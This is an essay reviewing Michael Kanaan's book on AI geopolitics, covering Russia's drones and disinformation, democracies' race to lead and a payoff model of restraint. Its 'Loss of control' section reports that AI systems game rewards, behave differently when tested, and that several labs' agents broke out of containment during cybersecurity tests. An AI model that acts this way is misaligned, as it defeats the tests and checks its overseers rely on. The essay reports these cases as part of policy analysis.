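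Russia seems to try both to persuade people and to spread mistrust. Some of Matryoshka's fake experts argued that Ukraine should surrender, a specific message that works only if people believe it. Other operations are closer to what Kanaan feared. Gordon (2026) reports in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* that they use AI to stoke mistrust of Western elections.

### The missing cyberattacks

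Joshua Huminski's main complaint about the chapter on Russia was that Kanaan had left out cyber warfare. He wrote in Diplomatic Courier that Russia had already probed Western infrastructure and signalled that it could severely disrupt it. He expected AI to make such attacks worse and thought they were arguably more worrying than deepfakes because they could do more damage.

Kanaan's omission of cyberattacks now looks serious. Konaev had included cyber war among Russia's main areas of AI investment in 2020. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, lists cyberattacks, disinformation and autonomous weapons among the ways Russia makes up for its weakness, according to OODA Loop's *Russia's AI Gambit*. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, cites a report by Anthropic that Russian operators were handing whole espionage and weapons projects to AI agents. Cyberattacks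 would also have suited Kanaan's argument, since they are another cheap way for a weaker country to hurt a stronger one.

### Weakness or values?

Kanaan holds that a government's political foundations predict how it will use AI, but most of his account of Russia is about its weakness. If weakness explains Russia's use of AI, a democracy in the same position should use it in much the same way, and Ukraine has. Its soldiers faced the same jamming and adopted the same remedy. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, reports that Ukraine began using AI on a large scale in 2025 to steer short-range drones through the last part of an attack, and extended it to longer-range drones in 2026.

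Dubow argues that Russia's foreign policy undermined its own AI programme. The seizure of Crimea in 2014 isolated Russian researchers just as the field was taking off, and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove technical talent abroad. Some of the weakness that Kanaan treats as a starting point therefore results from political choices, and so is not entirely separate from values.

His argument also works better for propaganda than for drones. Many countries with weak AI industries don't interfere in foreign elections. *No Water's Edge* (Wilde and Sherman, 2023) traces Russia's information war to the government's fixation on its own security, the kind of political cause Kanaan had in mind. China, which is not weak in AI, does something similar. *Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* (Siskind, 2026), written for a hawkish Washington think tank, goes so far as to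 say that Russia, China and Iran share one playbook for corrupting Western elections. Hanhijärvi, more cautiously, finds that China has traditionally cared more about its reputation and Russia more about spreading confusion, and that they echo each other only when their interests coincide. Knowing that a country is an autocracy therefore gives only a rough idea of what it will do with AI.

Kanaan could reply that a country shows its values by whom it attacks and what rules it follows, and that armies facing the same jammers will build similar drones. Russia's choice of targets supports him. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian forces using "human safari" tactics, which means hunting people, often civilians, with drones. CSIS finds that Russia has kept developing the V2U even though the drone has killed civilians. But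 people usually fly the drones in a human safari, so those attacks show very little about AI, though they show a good deal about how Russia conducts the war.

Russia officially says that humans must keep control of autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with removing the modem. Its draft AI law of March 2026 makes "traditional values" a principle of regulation, gives the security services a role in certifying systems, and exempts defence altogether. The European Union's AI Act also exempts military uses, so the exemption alone does not distinguish Russia.

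Human oversight remains critical in Ukraine's decisions to attack, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kanaan's argument needs this difference between Ukraine and Russia, but the war is making it harder to maintain. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. If Ukraine still requires a person to approve attacks when Russia does not, that will be better evidence for Kanaan than anything in his chapter on Russia.

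## Democracies: the case for leading and the objections to an AI race

Kanaan argues that democracies should respond to China and Russia by leading in AI. Just before calling on them to act "separately and together", he complains that governments have done little. In a passage quoted in Route Fifty's *Do you really understand AI?*, he writes that fewer than 30 of the world's 195 countries had an AI strategy and that there were fewer than ten international agreements on AI. He wants democracies to allow only uses of AI that respect their citizens' existing rights.

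### How Kanaan wants democracies to lead

"Let's stop trying to out-China China," Kanaan told VentureBeat. "Let's do what we do best." A democracy can't collect data as freely as a state that doesn't need permission, so he would rather democracies compete on accountability. He would tell foreign buyers of Chinese surveillance technology that they are also giving up privacy, free speech and meaningful oversight. He admits this is hard to explain to someone who just likes the product.

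Kanaan mostly uses "accountability" to mean admitting mistakes and fixing them. He gave 12 Geniuses several examples. In 2016 Microsoft quickly shut down Tay, a Twitter chatbot, after users taught it racist abuse within hours. Amazon changed its hiring practices when an algorithm exposed bias in them, and OpenAI released its GPT-3 text generator in stages. These examples all show companies correcting or restraining themselves. They are weaker evidence that a democratic government will admit mistakes with its own surveillance, and the comparison with China depends on that.

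Kanaan knows that a company's duty to its shareholders can conflict with ethics. He proposes a new argument to shareholders, that by doing right "we can do well", though he conceded that quarterly earnings probably did not reflect this yet. His interviewer at VentureBeat suggested that it might be true because a biased system also works badly. That reasoning is persuasive for a hiring tool that overlooks good candidates, but less so for a social network that makes its money by collecting data, as the interviewer also pointed out.

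His other remedy is public education, above all for children. He told VentureBeat that China has a machine-learning course of about twenty volumes that begins in kindergarten. In schools, at least, he seems quite willing to compete with China by using its own methods.

Kanaan hoped to hold repressive technology to about 20% of the world market rather than 60%, but he gave no source for these figures and did not say how to measure the share. The goal is still modest, since he expects repressive technology to survive and democracies would succeed by keeping most of the customers.

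The National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body that Kanaan praised warmly in 2020, made a similar argument in 2021 but proposed more expensive remedies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared for China's progress, and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

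Kanaan's argument requires only that democracies make buyers a better offer, but others have since made far more ambitious versions of it. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would advance quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Autocracies could then either become democracies and share in AI's benefits or face a military with better AI. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

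### The word "race"

Kanaan told VentureBeat that he deliberately kept "race" out of his title because the real concern was "the pursuit of power", and the subtitle refers to a "New Pursuit of Global Power". He is less careful in the opening chapter, where he describes "an unmistakable race" that took shape as machine learning improved and "quickened to a full sprint" after Putin's remark. He adds that if AI helps to shift power from the West to the East, "everything will change".

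The choice of title makes little difference, because a pursuit of global power is still a contest, and arguably a more frightening one than a race. Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, makes much the same complaint about *Four Battlegrounds*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Scharre avoids the term "arms race", but warns of "a creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism" unless democracies lead together. Siddarth replies that arms races rarely accompany advances in governance, and that avoiding the label does little to change this.

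### A rivalry without a finish line

Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military innovation, said in early 2020 that she was "absolutely exhausted" by talk of an AI arms race. AI "is not a weapons system", she told Gady in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, and American and Chinese researchers were still working together extensively. She thought this talk distracted people from the economy, on which long-term competitiveness depends, though she did not deny that the two militaries were rivals.

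Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), "There is no AI arms race." Countries in an arms race spend heavily on weapons to keep up with each other, but AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget, according to Rodriguez's summary of her interview with him. Scharre sees a competition over adoption instead. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that working out how to use a new technology, as armies once had to with the tank, matters more than getting it first. CNAS (2025), the think tank where he works, made a similar argument about whole economies, that America would not beat China just because its models scored better on tests.

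Kanaan could accept nearly all of this. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Like Kanaan's hope of 20%, that goal is about winning customers, and governments can compete hard for customers without building up arms. It does matter who sells to a city first, because a city that has built its camera network around one supplier is unlikely to switch soon.

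The objection therefore holds against the "full sprint" but not against the rivalry over markets. It also makes the rivalry less urgent, because if there is no finish line, a country that is behind this year can catch up later, and its government has time to test a system before using it.

### Can talk of a race cause one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous in itself, as is an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict might rise, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation.

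By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought the story was largely untrue. He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They thought the real race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, Transformer reports.

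Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story could become self-fulfilling. A small example comes from July 2025, when the United States published its AI Action Plan during a conference in Shanghai. The plan's first line declared a race for "global dominance". According to Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, a Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, and a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's wrote the Transformer article that relays it.

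*Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes the usual reply, that China would race whatever America did. China's 2017 plan predates most of the American talk, so that talk can't have created China's ambitions. And if China might race anyway, a country that holds back may suffer for it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two countries each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, and the table gives one country's payoffs.

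| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | −L |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

L is the harm of living under the rival's norms. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p − L(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is therefore the better choice only when p is greater than (2 + L)/(3 + L). If L is 0, the country needs to think there is more than a 2/3 chance that its rival will hold back. If L is 3, it needs to think the chance is more than 5/6.

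With his values argument, Kanaan is in effect claiming that L is large, and a larger L means that restraint requires more trust. Even someone who makes the argument sincerely and doesn't want a race gives their government a reason to run one. Suppose that racing alone has a payoff of 5, perhaps because the winner could dictate terms to everyone else. Racing is then always the better choice, even if the rival is certain to hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call the version in the table, where trust can solve the problem, a stag hunt.

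Critics of the race framing can dispute each of these numbers. Boasts about dominance lower p, because a government that expects its rival to race will probably race too. Evidence on Chinese surveillance exports suggests that L is smaller for an established democracy than for a weak one.

People who have thought carefully about losing an AI race may also come to fear it less. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition over AI. The researchers, who live in Britain and the United States and are committed to Western values, have "grown more accepting" of China winning, especially under an agreement that protects Western states' autonomy. They consider that far better than a global catastrophe. Their games are evidence of how players imagine China, but not necessarily of how China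 would behave.

### Whether democracies keep their own norms

In 2020 Kanaan called AI "inherently the one bipartisan thing we have". He pointed out that federal agencies had begun work on AI under Barack Obama and that Donald Trump's first administration had approved and published it. This continuity ended in January 2025, when Trump, on the first day of his second term, revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required the developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.

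*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) calls the order "thin gruel" to begin with, so Americans may not have lost much protection. The justification for dropping it is a bigger problem for Kanaan's argument than the loss itself. Sacks defended the decision by saying that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Kanaan's argument was that democracies should lead so that their norms would spread, but here the wish to lead was a reason to drop one of those norms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a wider pattern of American politicians using the arms race to justify deregulation.

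Companies had made the argument earlier, including about facial recognition, a technology that particularly worries Kanaan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in such areas. Democracies also do not always have the stricter data laws. According to Siddarth's summary, Scharre notes that China limits data collection by companies more strictly than the United States does.

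Kanaan's best defence is that he promises accountability rather than good behaviour. Americans could read about the revocation the same day, and they can criticize it, lobby their state legislatures for stricter laws and elect someone who will reverse it. A Uyghur with a low score in Xinjiang can do none of this, and one bad decision does not cancel that large difference. But correcting a mistake can take years, and a foreign government deciding whose norms to adopt may notice that America's can change with an election.

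The European Union's data protection rules have influenced law around the world, although Europe has never led in AI. A democracy with a large market may therefore be able to influence how others use AI through its laws, without leading in the technology. The EU's supporters hoped that its AI law would have the same effect, but *Silicon Sovereigns* finds that most other governments have been wary of regulating because they fear driving innovation elsewhere.

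### Loss of control

Kanaan largely dismissed the fear that AI might escape human control. In the book he treats it as a misperception from science fiction, in which AI becomes conscious and develops "its own autonomous, evil intent". On 12 Geniuses he doubted that AI would ever get that far, and said there was already a more urgent danger to worry about. Many people who worked with AI would have agreed with him in 2020.

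However, the danger does not depend on consciousness or malice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that developers train AI systems with rewards, which only roughly represent what people want. A capable system may find unintended ways to earn the reward, or harm people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Its developers may not discover this in time, because the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently.

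In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reported that their agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them during cybersecurity tests, according to a summary on the CNAS page for *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021). The escapes were far from a takeover, and the companies deserve credit for reporting them. But they are hard to reconcile with Kanaan's view that the danger lies in how people choose to use AI, because nobody chose to have the agents escape.

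China and the United States share this danger, and a race would make it worse. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together. Some officials openly accept the added risk. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Kanaan spent his career among national-security experts. Scharre told TIME that they tend to put staying ahead first, and that his own worry about accidents with military AI is a minority view among them.

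Loss of control also changes the invented payoffs. Suppose it lowers each country's payoff by 2 when one of them races and by 4 when both do, since an AI system that escaped would not stay within one country. With L at 3, restraint is now the better choice when p is greater than 1/2, down from 5/6. Even in the version where racing alone originally had a payoff of 5, restraint is better when p is greater than 3/4. A shared danger can therefore reduce the trust each country needs in the other to choose restraint.

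Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of its advantage for safety, which a country in a close race could not risk doing. This is the best reply available to Kanaan because it makes leading a condition of being careful. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that China would not attack first to stop America from pulling ahead and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. Hegseth's remark is a reason to doubt the second assumption. The lead is also small, with the best Chinese models only some months behind.

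Meanwhile, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) adds that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

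*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments described the dialogue in almost the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and that the next round is due by the end of November. But President Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

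So far China and the United States have agreed to talk, but neither has accepted a limit that the other could check. This is still closer to the binding international agreement that Muhammad Yunus called for in his endorsement of *T-Minus AI* than to anything Kanaan proposed. An incident channel requires only that both countries want to avoid the same accident, even if they disagree about human dignity.
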